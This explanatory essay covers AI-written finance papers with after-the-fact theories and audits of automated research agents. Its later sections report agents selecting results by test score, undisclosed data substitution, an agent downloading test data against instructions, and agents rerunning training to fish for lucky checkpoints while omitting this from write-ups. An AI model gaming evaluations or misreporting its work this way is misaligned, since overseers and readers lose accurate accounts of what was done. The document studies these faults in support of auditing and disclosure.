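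### One ratio, four theories

Novy-Marx and Velikov first asked GPT-3.5-turbo to name the signals. It gave the name "Operating Liquidity Margin" to a company's current assets (cash, inventory and other assets it expects to turn into cash within a year) divided by its earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. A higher profit margin is good news, but this ratio rises when a company earns less from the same current assets. The name "Inventory Efficiency Ratio" is wrong, because that signal divides the change in common stock by the cost of goods sold and uses no inventory figure.

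Novy-Marx and Velikov then gave a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a report of each signal's test results and had it write the paper's text. For the introduction, they prompted it to write about 300 words of "hypothesis development", with economic mechanisms and citations, followed by 300 words on the results. They also instructed it to avoid speculation and to distinguish correlation from causation. The model wrote three papers with different theories for each of the 96 signals, 288 in all, and they attributed the papers to a fictional "I. M. Harking". Mining and testing the signals took about a day of computing, and each paper took less than a minute, according to a summary they wrote for a Harvard Law School forum.

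The journal version of Novy-Marx and Velikov's *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026) covers 95 signals. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote four papers for each signal, 380 in all, according to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*. The project's website lists the papers' four frameworks: slow diffusion of information, production-based pricing, consumption-based pricing and a free choice.

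The table sketches how each framework could explain either higher or lower returns for companies with a high Operating Liquidity Margin. The explanations are illustrations, not quotations from the generated papers.

| Framework | High values, higher returns | High values, lower returns |
|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion: investors take time to notice news | Investors overlook the safety that plentiful cash provides, and prices rise as they notice | Investors overlook a pile of unsold goods, and prices fall as they notice |
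| Production-based: returns follow from companies' investment decisions | Companies whose investors demand high returns build fewer factories and keep their assets liquid | Companies whose investors accept low returns expand and build up stock |
| Consumption-based: investors want extra return from shares that fall when they must cut their own spending | Thin earnings make these companies fragile in a recession | Liquid assets protect these companies in a recession |
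| Free choice | Managers with spare resources can seize opportunities | Managers with spare resources waste them |

Some of these theories contradict each other. In the slow-diffusion theory, investors get the price wrong, while in the consumption-based theory they price a risk correctly. These can't both be the main cause of the same pattern, so if the papers present them as the main cause, at least 95 of the 380 papers are wrong about it, however careful the screening was.

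The model also invented some references. In the working paper, Novy-Marx and Velikov say that most citations of classic papers were accurate, and that the fictitious ones tended to appear when the model tried to cite more specific or recent work. They had not yet measured how often this happened. Readers can catch an invented reference by looking it up, but they can't check whether a mechanism is real that way. If models invent fewer references, readers will lose that warning sign, and the mechanisms will be just as hard to check.

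### Hypothesising after the results are known

In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named this practice HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known". He defined it as presenting a hypothesis that came after the results as if it had come before them. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) distinguishes HARKing from openly presenting a hypothesis formed after the results, which some researchers call THARKing (the T is for "transparently"). The generated papers fit Kerr's definition because they develop a hypothesis and then report results that the model had already read. Novy-Marx and Velikov disclose in their article about these papers that the results came first.

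HARKing doesn't change a signal's t-statistic, which is the same whether a theory came before the result, after it or not at all. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) points out that Kerr did not claim that HARKing produces more false positives. He worried that researchers would build theories on the false positives that occur anyway. If one of the 96 signals is a false positive, three papers now offer theories to explain it.

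Bayes' rule shows how much a theory written in this way is worth as evidence. Let R be the test result, T the text of a paper, and H₁ and H₂ two rival theories. Then

P(H₁ | R, T) / P(H₂ | R, T) = [P(H₁ | R) / P(H₂ | R)] × [P(T | R, H₁) / P(T | R, H₂)].

The last factor is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the text was if H₁ is true with how probable it was if H₂ is true. Suppose T is the consumption-based paper on the Operating Liquidity Margin. The model wrote it from the test report and an instruction to give a consumption-based theory. It would have received the same report and instruction if slow diffusion had caused the pattern, so the text was equally probable either way and the likelihood ratio is 1. A reader who gave the consumption-based theory a 25% chance after seeing the result should still give it 25% after reading the paper.

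The result itself can't choose between the theories either, because the model wrote each of them to fit it.

The free-choice papers are a partial exception, because the model picks the theory and may have learned something in training about which theories tend to hold up. If it would pick a certain theory 30% of the time when that theory is true and 25% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and its pick raises the probability that the theory is true from 25% to 29%. This is weak evidence, and it comes from earlier research the model absorbed rather than from the new result.

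A theory gains more support from a correct prediction that its rivals don't make. Slow diffusion implies that the pattern is strongest among companies that few analysts follow, while consumption-based pricing implies losses in recessions. If a new finding is 80% likely under one theory and 40% likely under its rival, it doubles the odds in favour of the first. Novy-Marx and Velikov recommend judging economic stories partly by such predictions. The finding has to be new to the model, whose report already covered a wide range of tests.

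Some researchers think readers don't need to know when a hypothesis was formed. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* argues that overly flexible theorising tends to produce rationales that visibly lack coherence and depth, and that readers can take this into account. This argument depends on readers being able to recognise a weak theory. Novy-Marx and Velikov found the generated mechanisms plausible and the introductions remarkably similar to real ones. This was their own judgement, and they were still only considering an evaluation by other finance professors when they wrote the working paper.

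### Whether published theories help prediction

Human researchers also find patterns first and explain them later. According to Novy-Marx and Velikov, journal editors and reviewers often demand an "economic story" even when others could explain the result better. Many economists still believe theory helps separate lasting patterns from flukes.

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, tested that belief. They started with 212 signals from academic journals, dropped those with very low returns in replication or too few later years, and kept at most two per paper, which left 173. For each of these, they searched the same 29,315 mechanical signals that Novy-Marx and Velikov used and kept every one whose t-statistic exceeded 2 in the published paper's sample period. About 6,000 qualified each time, and they used the average return of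 those signals as the benchmark. They rescaled all the returns to 1% a month within the original period and compared what happened afterwards.

The published signals kept 53% of their original return and the mined ones kept 51%, a difference of 0.02 percentage points a month. Mining also found the same subjects as the published research. In data from 1963 to 1980, the accounting items with the highest t-statistics concerned investment, new shares and debt, inventories, and earnings surprises. Much of the published work on these subjects appeared decades later. The change in common stock, which underlies 37 of Novy-Marx and Velikov's signals, had the highest t-statistic. Its return was 66% of the earlier level from 1981 to 2004 and 34% after 2004.

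Mining doesn't work on every kind of data. Chen and colleagues also formed 3,160 portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, and those that had done well in the original periods earned about nothing later. Choosing to search accounts rather than ticker symbols takes background knowledge, which amounts to a modest theory. The comparison measures what theories about particular signals add to that knowledge.

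To see whether the type of theory mattered, Chen and colleagues read each paper and classified its explanation. The papers attributed 34 signals to risk and 105 to mispricing (investors' mistakes), and took no side on 34. Signals with a risk explanation lost 66% of their return after the sample period, against 43% for the others. The gap of 23 percentage points has a standard error of 15, so it could easily be chance. But there is strong evidence that the risk-based returns fell, even though a reward for bearing risk should last as long as the risk does. Mispricing theories allow returns to fade once investors learn of their mistake, so fading is much weaker evidence for or against them.

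In the newer version quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2026), both groups keep about half of their predictive power. Only research that takes no side on the explanation shows signs of doing better than mining. Chen and Dim (2023) got a similar result with another approach to mining in *High-Throughput Asset Pricing*. They searched 140,000 strategies with a method that shrinks lucky-looking returns towards more typical ones, and the strategies it selected later performed about as well as those in top finance journals.

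One reply is that publication itself changes the returns. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) studied 97 published signals and found that returns were 26% lower outside the original samples and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute the 32-point difference to investors trading on the research. A sound theory about investors' mistakes could therefore fail to show an advantage because people acted on it. Chen and colleagues can't rule this out, because returns fluctuate too much for them to tell when a signal began to fade or why. A five-year average of a typical signal's return has a standard error of 0.45 percentage points a month, against an average return of 0.72% in the original samples.

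Published results may also reflect selection among methods. *Looking Under the Hood of Data-Mining* (2022) re-examined 92 published signals and found that the original papers' choices, such as how often to rebalance a portfolio, raised monthly returns by 0.23 percentage points over random combinations of choices from the same literature. More than half of that advantage disappeared outside the original samples. If such choices inflated the published returns more than the search inflated the mined ones, the comparison understates what the theories contributed.

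Chen and colleagues name further limits in the newer version's conclusion, reprinted in himaginary's *does peer reviewed research help predict stock returns* (2026). They studied one signal at a time, whereas many investors combine signals, and the papers they examined date from 1973 to 2016. Some signals also differ from the average. In *The Emperor Has No Alpha*, a trader's account of the December 2025 version, Varma reports that momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, later earned 0.72% a month against 0.52% for its mined rivals. The classic signal based on company size earned 0.15%, less than the 0.42% from mined signals.

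These replies limit what the study shows about good theories, but they don't support the generated papers, whose signals were chosen without using the theories.

### A defence of theorising afterwards

Chen (2025), one of the three people who compared published and mined signals, argues in *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* that forming theories after seeing the data is usually better than forming them before. In his simplest model, theory rules out some ideas, and researchers have a noisy measurement of the quality of each remaining one. A researcher who picks the idea with the best measurement will overestimate its quality because of the winner's curse. But that idea will still be better on average than one picked before looking at the data, so someone who wants a good investment strategy should prefer it.

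Chen then allows some theories to be better than others, which makes the case for committing in advance clearer. One illustration has 100 ideas whose true quality varies only half as much as the noise. A researcher with a good theory considers only the two best ideas, while one with a bad theory can't tell the ideas apart. Journals publish any idea whose measured quality is above 2.

| | Good theory passes | Bad theory passes | Likelihood ratio |
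|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher commits before seeing the data | 21% | 4% | 5.6 |
| Researcher chooses after seeing the data | 37% | 98% | 0.4 |

These percentages follow from Chen's assumptions. If researchers commit first, a published success is good evidence for the theory behind it. If they choose afterwards, a bad theory nearly always passes, because its author takes the best of 100 measurements, and a success counts slightly against the theory. Chen picked the numbers to make this effect large. He believes that in economics today the gain from looking at huge datasets usually outweighs the effect. He takes the poor performance of published signals as a sign that good theories are rare.

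Chen's argument depends on theory ruling some ideas out. Novy-Marx and Velikov's language model wrote three theories for every signal, and the table of sketches suggests that it could have done the same if the results had pointed the other way. Theory that flexible rules nothing out, so the benefit in Chen's model comes entirely from the data. His argument supports using the mined signals but gives no reason to believe the papers' explanations for them.

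### An agent that commits first

In *Can AI Do Financial Research?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model state its reasons before each test. Their agent writes a formula from 66 accounting items and 24 operations, predicts whether high values will mean higher or lower returns, and gives an economic mechanism. A fixed program tests the formula and sends back the results, which the agent uses in its next proposals. Over seven rounds, the agent made 280 proposals, each combining two themes, such as profitability and investment.

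Of these, 159 were statistically significant in the predicted direction. If the formulas had no predictive value and the directions were chosen by coin toss, about seven would have been. The agent's predictions could fail, and 121 did, whereas none of the 288 generated papers could fail in this way. In the first round, before the agent had any feedback, 44% of proposals succeeded. But the agent may have known some of the answers rather than reasoned its way to them, because the data run from 1963 to 2024 and the model had presumably learned from published research on much of that period.

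In later rounds the agent certainly had some earlier test results to work from. It first proposed that companies with more profit per dollar of research spending would earn higher returns, but the test showed a strong effect in the opposite direction. It then proposed that the amount of research spending mattered more and built a new signal around that, which did well. The new hypothesis came before its own test but after a closely related test on the same data. The success rate rose to 78% by the sixth round, and some of that rise may reflect accumulated feedback from this particular history. Liu and colleagues therefore call the whole loop an in-sample search and rely on stricter tests afterwards. Only 38 signals still predicted returns when they tested the signals together, and about six to nine survived the strictest filters, which included corrections for the number of attempts and comparisons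 with 209 published signals.

Liu and colleagues also compared the agent with a program that searched for signals without a language model. The agent found a larger share of significant ones, but it combined items across two themes, while the program combined them only within one. The agent's advantage could therefore come from the wider range of combinations, so the comparison can't show that stating a mechanism helped.

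A successful advance prediction is stronger evidence for the direction of an effect than for the mechanism behind it. Suppose the agent predicts that companies with heavy debt and fast-growing factories will earn low returns, because they are fragile and investors are slow to see it. Low returns would support the predicted direction, since the prediction could have failed. But they would also fit a theory in which investors knowingly accept low returns from such companies. To separate the two theories, the agent would have to name in advance something for which they predict different results, such as how the shares move when the companies announce their earnings, and test it on held-out data.

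## Research systems that pick results by test score and write them up

In Liu and colleagues' finance study, a language model proposed the formulas and a fixed program tested them. In other systems, language models plan the experiments, run them, decide which result to report and write the paper. The paper presents one experiment and gives reasons for its design, but it usually doesn't list the experiments that were not chosen.

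Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 are two prominent open-source systems of this kind. Both mostly do research on machine learning.

### How the two systems choose an experiment

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that starts from a person's research idea. Language models read related papers, agree on a plan and prepare the data. One component then writes a program for the experiment and runs it, trying up to three repairs if it fails. If the program works, another language model reads the plan, code and output and scores the program from 0 to 1 for how closely it meets the plan's goals. The system keeps a collection of the highest-scoring programs, draws one at random, has a model change it, and repeats the process.

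A separate component turns the results into a paper, and a model scores that too. Such scores can be too high. When Schmidgall and colleagues had the system's papers reviewed, automated reviewers gave them an average of 6.1 out of 10, compared with 3.8 from human reviewers.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system built at Sakana AI and partner institutions. The system works in four stages: a prototype, tuning, the main experiments and ablations. Within each stage it grows a tree of experiments, in which each new experiment repairs or refines an earlier one. A language model chooses which experiments to extend based on performance figures, the course of training and the quality of the plots. At the end of a stage, a model picks the best experiment as the starting point for the next stage. After the last stage, a model writes the paper in a single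 pass and another revises it.

The system also reruns each stage's winner with new random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training, and reports the mean and spread. This partly guards against the winner's curse. Averaging over new seeds removes the luck the winner had with its original seed, but every rerun uses the same test examples, so any luck with those remains.

In both systems a language model does the filtering based on several kinds of evidence, so the choice is less transparent than the customer-list firm's rule of keeping the highest count. The instruction to score a program by how well it meets the plan doesn't show how much weight the model gives to test results. To find out, someone has to change the test results and see whether the choice changes.

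### Reversing the test results

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, did this with both systems. They invented a task so that it could not have been in the models' training data. A program receives a row of coloured shapes and has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting it, for instance that the row has exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape.

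The program learns from 20,000 training examples, and researchers compare versions of it on 5,000 validation examples. The 10,000 test examples are for measuring the final version once. If a system also uses them to choose that version, they are no longer held-out data.

Luo and colleagues took five candidates from the logs of each of 20 projects. The candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results, from candidate 1 (best) to candidate 5 (worst). The researchers showed all five to the system's evaluator and recorded its pick. Then they reversed the order of the test results, so that candidate 5 had the best and candidate 1 the worst, and left the training and validation results unchanged. They ran each condition ten times per project, for a total of 200 trials per condition.

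| Candidate's rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The original condition can't show which of the three results the evaluator relied on, because candidate 1 was best on all of them. In the reversed condition, only the test results changed. An evaluator that ignored them would have picked the candidates at the same rates as before, while one that followed only test results would have picked candidate 5 every time. Both systems fall in between, with The AI Scientist-v2 closer to following only test results. In about four of five reversed trials, it chose either the candidate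 with the best validation results or the one with the best test results.

The 200 trials are repeats on 20 projects, so they provide less information than trials on 200 separate projects would. But picks of the worst candidate rose from 0 to 98, an increase far too large to be due to chance.

Some of the picks may have moved away from candidate 1 because a program with excellent validation results and poor test results can look broken, and a careful researcher might hesitate to report it. That is a weak justification for choosing candidate 5, whose good test results were just as hard to reconcile with its poor validation results. Agent Laboratory's evaluator may also have been following its instructions, because the task named an accuracy to match and a high test result could count as meeting the plan's goals.

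The experiment measured the evaluators' choices, not how much the reported scores were inflated. The inflation could be small with 10,000 test examples. If five programs are all 80% accurate, their best test score will be about half a point too high on average. With 100 test examples it would be nearly 5 points too high, and these systems sometimes cut the data down without being asked.

The reasons in the paper can mislead readers even when the score is nearly right. Suppose a paper says its method best carried out the research plan. A reader who believes this would expect candidate 1 to be kept regardless of the test results. In the reversed trials, that reader would be wrong more than half the time with either system.

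### Faults that were absent, and some that were not expected

Luo and colleagues also checked whether the systems trained on the test data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, so that even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest training on the test data. The AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs because it had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with examples it made itself, not because it had trained on the test data. Its papers did not always mention the replacement. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of 20 runs. In one, it logged faster prototyping as the reason but left the substitution out of the paper.

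The researchers found no evidence of deliberate metric misuse either. They gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the noise so that scores on one looked worse. Neither system consistently reported the measure with the better-looking scores. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the prompt listed first. When the shape-based measure came first, all 20 papers used only that measure, and when the colour-based one came first, 17 of 20 used both. The AI Scientist-v2 used neither in 16 of 40 runs and chose its own measures instead.

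Agent Laboratory's choice of benchmarks (standard datasets for comparing methods) was similarly arbitrary. Asked to pick four of 20, it took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it chose any. The AI Scientist-v2 favoured easy benchmarks only when it could see the best known score on each. Easy benchmarks made up 47% of its picks with those scores and 18% without them. A reader of a single paper would not see either pattern, because four benchmarks with a sentence of justification look like an ordinary decision.

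### An audit with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues tested whether an overseer could detect such faults by giving finished projects to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asking whether each had a particular fault. They assembled 200 projects for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without. They gave the model either the paper alone or the paper with the code and the logs of every experiment. In the table, "caught" is the share of faulty projects that the model flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of sound projects that it flagged.

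| Fault | Paper alone: accuracy | Caught | False alarms | With logs and code: accuracy | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing results by test score | 53.5% | 32% | 25% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 67% | 52% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 47% | 56% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading measures | 49.0% | 42% | 44% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |

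Random guessing would be right half the time, so the auditor learned almost nothing about selection from the paper. This is expected, because a paper about the best of thirty experiments can be word for word the same as a paper about the only experiment run. The logs contain most of a selection record, since the auditor can use them to count the experiments, read the results the paper leaves out, and check whether the system had already seen test scores when it made its choice.

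Giving the auditor the logs and code doubled the share of selection faults it caught but did not reduce its false alarms. In the experiment, where half the projects had the fault, about 71% of its accusations were correct. If only one project in ten had the fault, about 22% would be. That accuracy is enough for choosing which projects a person should read closely, but much too low for rejecting papers automatically.

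Several features of the study limit how far its figures generalize. It covered two systems running on 2025 models, and one research task. Some faults, including training on test data, were so rare that the researchers planted them by hand and edited the logs to match. The logs were therefore certain to contain evidence of the planted faults, but they may not contain evidence of faults that arise naturally. The auditor was told which fault to look for each time, which made the faults easier to find, but it was a small, fast model that newer ones have surpassed. The table combines the effects of logs and code, so it doesn't show which helped more.

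### Newer agents that rerun and keep the best

Agents from 2026 can select results without a separate evaluator. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips each to invent a training technique that beat a strong baseline. Epoch AI compared the results with those of SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

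Both agents struggled and began to repeat nearly identical training runs and keep the lucky results. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the measures. Sol did not mention its own reruns at all in its write-up. Without the lucky results, Fable 5's technique gave no improvement. Sol's achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after Owen and Bye also adjusted for its slower training.

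The two write-ups described their techniques in detail and credited them with the scores, although the techniques did little and selection produced the scores. A write-up can also omit causes other than selection, as two later models show. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it had probably learned about in training. It searched the supplied code for the name "SDPO" but never mentioned the technique in its write-up. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main novelty, but that change contributed little to its score.

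Owen and Bye think it is unclear whether the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent. The result is the same for someone who relies on the write-up. In each case, the agents' transcripts and code exposed the problem.

Agents can also mistake luck for progress during a project. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) scored existing records of agents' work, including 310 experiments in a contest to train a small language model faster and 150 in a chip-design task. For each experiment, it compared the agent's written verdict with whether the result really beat the previous best.

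In the training contest, agents built later experiments on 91% of the results they called improvements and 20% of those they called failures, so their written verdicts did predict what they would do next. Only 16% of the supposed improvements were real, but the verdicts of failure were nearly always right, since only 1% of those results had beaten the best so far. On the chip task, the verdicts predicted hardly anything. There, 29% of the supposed improvements and 20% of the supposed failures were real improvements, and agents built on 52% of the first group and 60% of the second. An overseer who read only the verdicts would have had a reasonable idea of how the agents worked in the training contest but would have been misled about the chip task.

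### Records that an auditor can search

Whether logs help also depends on how a system organises them. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, built a research system that stores every query, result and version of the code in a structured tree. To test it, they took 50 claims from its final report on classifying stars, falsified 25 of them to make the results look better, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the false ones. They measured its performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model catches most of the false claims and flags few true ones. The model scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with the report alone.

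The same auditor did worse on the records of two other systems, and one of its failures was directly about selection. A report had originally included a warning that the agent used the same validation data both to choose its model and to measure it. Queen and colleagues deleted the warning, and all three auditors who checked that claim missed the deletion. The evidence was still in the files, but it was scattered across separate experiments.

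Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour each to find planted errors in a generated paper. Four had the paper and the code, and only one of the 21 problems they reported matched a planted error. The other four also had the full records and an AI assistant to search them, and 14 of their 33 reported problems matched. The groups are tiny, and the test can't separate how much the records helped from how much the assistant did. Still, the results suggest that a rule requiring only code would achieve little when reviewers have an hour.

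During the project, one such assistant traced a set of stored predictions to the test data, which the system had downloaded despite instructions not to. The researchers returned to the last clean checkpoint, blocked the download and reran the work from there.

These tests used claims that contradict the record. Silent selection need not do so, since an agent can run fifty experiments and report only the best one, with every figure correct. An auditor who only checks each claim against its source will pass that paper, because catching the selection requires finding out what else the agent ran.

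*Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems, and only 21 of the 135 resulting papers passed its integrity check. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) then traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of these papers by hand. About four in five of the numbers without proper support were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. Searching the files for a number is therefore a poor test, and it accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed figures. Misattribution is a separate fault from selection, since a number from the wrong run isn't necessarily flattering. But because it happens, a useful selection record has to tie each reported number to a particular run.

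Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that does this matching. When it certified a number as traceable, human checkers agreed in 78 of 85 cases. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims, and most of the others were traceable too. Pass rates for whole papers also depend on the judge. The researchers had a second model re-examine 30 papers, and it passed twice as many as the benchmark's official judge.

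Systems designed around such links seem to do better. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a system's accepted claims failed to match the sources, code or experiments behind them. The rate was 3.6% to 16.7% in their own system, which sets the required comparisons before each stage, and this was lower than in three other systems on every comparison. They audited their own design, so an outside check would be useful.

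### Disclosing the runs that lost

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every paper from an automated system, and that they audit what they receive. In 2025, when they made this recommendation, reviewers mostly judged the final paper and only occasionally the code. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) suggests building on the existing reproducibility checklists and code-submission programmes for human researchers. It also warns against leaving the checking to automated reviewers. Studies have found that these reviewers overrate papers written by language models and penalise critical statements.

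*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) is more specific about what a system should record. It asks for the candidates, the evaluators' outputs, the selection decisions and the evidence for each claim, which together amount to a selection record. The agent described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) already keeps something similar. It commits its plans before running the experiments that use them, marks whether each claim is exploratory, and can add to its records but not rewrite them. The dated plans also guard against HARKing, because readers can see which hypotheses came before the results.

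How far a log can be trusted depends partly on who writes it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), a report on four attempts at automated research, advises logging everything and has the agent record its decisions and the reasons for them. Such notes can be revealing, as Fable 5's were. But a model's note on why it kept a run is also a model-written rationale, so it has the same weaknesses as the paper. The scores and the number of runs should come from the software that executed them. Even that record will be incomplete if an agent can run experiments outside the logged environment, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't detect what the logs never recorded.

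Full logs are also too long for most readers. Readers would learn most of what matters about the choice from a sentence in the paper such as "we ran 37 versions and report the one with the highest test accuracy," and an auditor could check that sentence against the logs. Readers could also use the count and the other scores to apply the statistical corrections for a winner's score.

Discarded runs are also useful because later research systems learn from what earlier ones publish. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, points out that if about 92% of published psychology hypotheses appear as successes and only 36% of studies replicate, the literature looks 56 percentage points more successful than it should. An automated evaluator biased toward positive findings then selects which hypotheses enter the next round. Chauhan estimates that such a pipeline more than doubles the distortion,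 but the estimate multiplies three assumed factors, and nobody has measured the effect in a working system. The proposed remedy, a database of null results that research systems can consult, doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Papers written by AI systems sometimes report failures. Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers by The AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, and one scored well enough for acceptance. That paper reported that a proposed training method brought no significant improvement and sometimes did harm. The reviewers welcomed the negative result and asked for a better explanation of why the method should have worked.

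## A research agent with stated hypotheses against repeated sampling

Complete logs let an auditor count an agent's experiments, but they don't show whether the reasons in the logs made the experiments better. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tested this with an agent that must state its reasons before each experiment. The paper's first version, from August, credited much of the agent's success to this requirement. The November update reports a controlled experiment in which repeated sampling from the same language model did better than the full agent.

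In the customer-list example, a model praised program F after the filter had kept it, so the praise can't have affected the result. Smith's agent writes its hypothesis first, then code to match it, so a good hypothesis could lead to better code.

### How the agent works

Proteins called transcription factors control genes by attaching to DNA at places that share a short pattern of letters, known as a motif. Smith's agent had to write a program that finds a given protein's motif from about 200 stretches of DNA that the protein attaches to. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real stretch matches the motif better than a randomly chosen control. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. In the original search, the controls were shuffled copies of the real stretches.

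In each round, the agent reads a report on which proteins its last program handled badly. It then writes a plan that includes a hypothesis, an expected score range, the change to the code, why the change should help, and the result that would refute the hypothesis. After the test, it has to reconcile its prediction with the result. A separate program, which the agent can't edit, scores the code and keeps it only if the score has improved. The agent's reasons can therefore shape the code it proposes, but they aren't used in deciding whether to keep it.

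If seven to ten rounds bring no improvement, a second agent proposes a different approach. Smith named it Kuhn, after the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. It doesn't see past experiments, and its prompt includes a randomly generated conjecture and an idea from an unrelated field, such as how architects plan for structural failure.

The search produced an algorithm called DALE. On data for 132 proteins, DALE had an average AUROC of 0.842, against 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool for the task. It did better than STREME on 88 of the 132 and ran 11 times faster. The winner's curse can't explain much of this lead. The search had scored candidates on at most 15 proteins, and DALE's best score during the search was 0.846, hardly higher than its average on the 132. DALE also led, by 0.891 to 0.863, on 53 proteins with real stretches of the genome as controls. However, STREME's top motif more often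 closely matched a known motif in a reference database.

### Reasons in the log

The log records each hypothesis, prediction, score and decision, and much of it reads like a scientist's notebook. In one entry, the agent expected letting the motif's width vary to raise the score for the protein CTCF by 0.01 to 0.02. The score fell by 0.03, and the agent explained that the scoring penalises long motifs when the controls are shuffled. In August, Smith argued that hundreds of such corrections build "an increasingly accurate causal model of the benchmark".

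The main evidence was a comparison of two phases of the project. In the first, the agent had a loose prompt and stalled at a score of 0.664, with no improvement in its last 49 runs. Smith then made five changes, including the structured plan and the Kuhn agent. The new search reached 0.709 within 11 experiments and 0.846 within ten days. But one of the changes replaced synthetic test data with real data, so the scores before and after aren't comparable. Another restored detailed feedback that a script had been deleting before the agent could read it. Smith acknowledged that the comparison couldn't show how much each change contributed, and estimated that a controlled test would take billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

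The August version also pointed to the way scores rose and fell. The change in score reversed direction in 65% of runs, and successive changes had a correlation of −0.45. Smith took this as a sign that the agent was making large corrections after failures instead of exploring at random. However, unrelated random scores behave in almost the same way. Suppose three runs have independent scores X₁, X₂ and X₃, each with variance σ². The two changes are X₂ − X₁ and X₃ − X₂. X₂ appears in both with opposite signs, so their covariance is −σ². Each change has variance 2σ², so the correlation is

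−σ² / 2σ² = −0.5.

The direction reverses whenever the middle score is the highest or lowest of the three, which happens two thirds of the time. A large rise also usually follows a very low score, because most scores aren't that low. These figures aren't evidence that the agent was learning, but they don't prove that it was exploring at random either, because an agent that learns from noisy results could produce similar ones.

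### Fifteen rounds against fifteen draws

For the November version, Smith ran a controlled test and preregistered it, committing to the design and analysis before seeing the results. The test compared ten versions of the loop, or arms, from the full framework down to a minimal prompt with no framework. Each arm had ten runs, and each run had 15 rounds that counted towards its budget.

The control was best-of-n with n = 15, in which the model never sees any scores. A single set of 15 could be lucky or unlucky, so the comparison uses the expected best of 15. One can calculate this from a larger pool of draws, as Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, do for repeated runs of code evolution. If the pool holds m scores, sorted from lowest x₍₁₎ to highest x₍ₘ₎, then

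E[best of k] = Σ x₍ᵢ₎ · C(i−1, k−1) / C(m, k), summed from i = k to m,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score x₍ᵢ₎ is the best of a set when the other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 scores below it. With a pool of 0.70, 0.78, 0.80 and 0.86, for example, there are six possible pairs. The best score is 0.86 in three of them, 0.80 in two and 0.78 in one, so the expected best of two is 0.827.

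| Method | Average training score |
|---|---|
| Full framework, 15 rounds | 0.794 |
| Expected best of 15 independent draws | about 0.846 |
| Minimal prompt in a loop, 15 rounds | 0.890 |

Smith made 15 draws with a prompt that left out the framework. The full framework did worse than this sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. With the same number of tokens, sampling would have had over a hundred draws, which could only have raised its expected best score. Seven of the ten arms failed to beat the 15 draws.

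A loop can lose to sampling even if its average candidate is no worse, because candidates that build on one another tend to be alike. Suppose every candidate's score has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and every pair of scores has correlation ρ. For normally distributed scores, the expected best of n is

μ + σκₙ√(1 − ρ),

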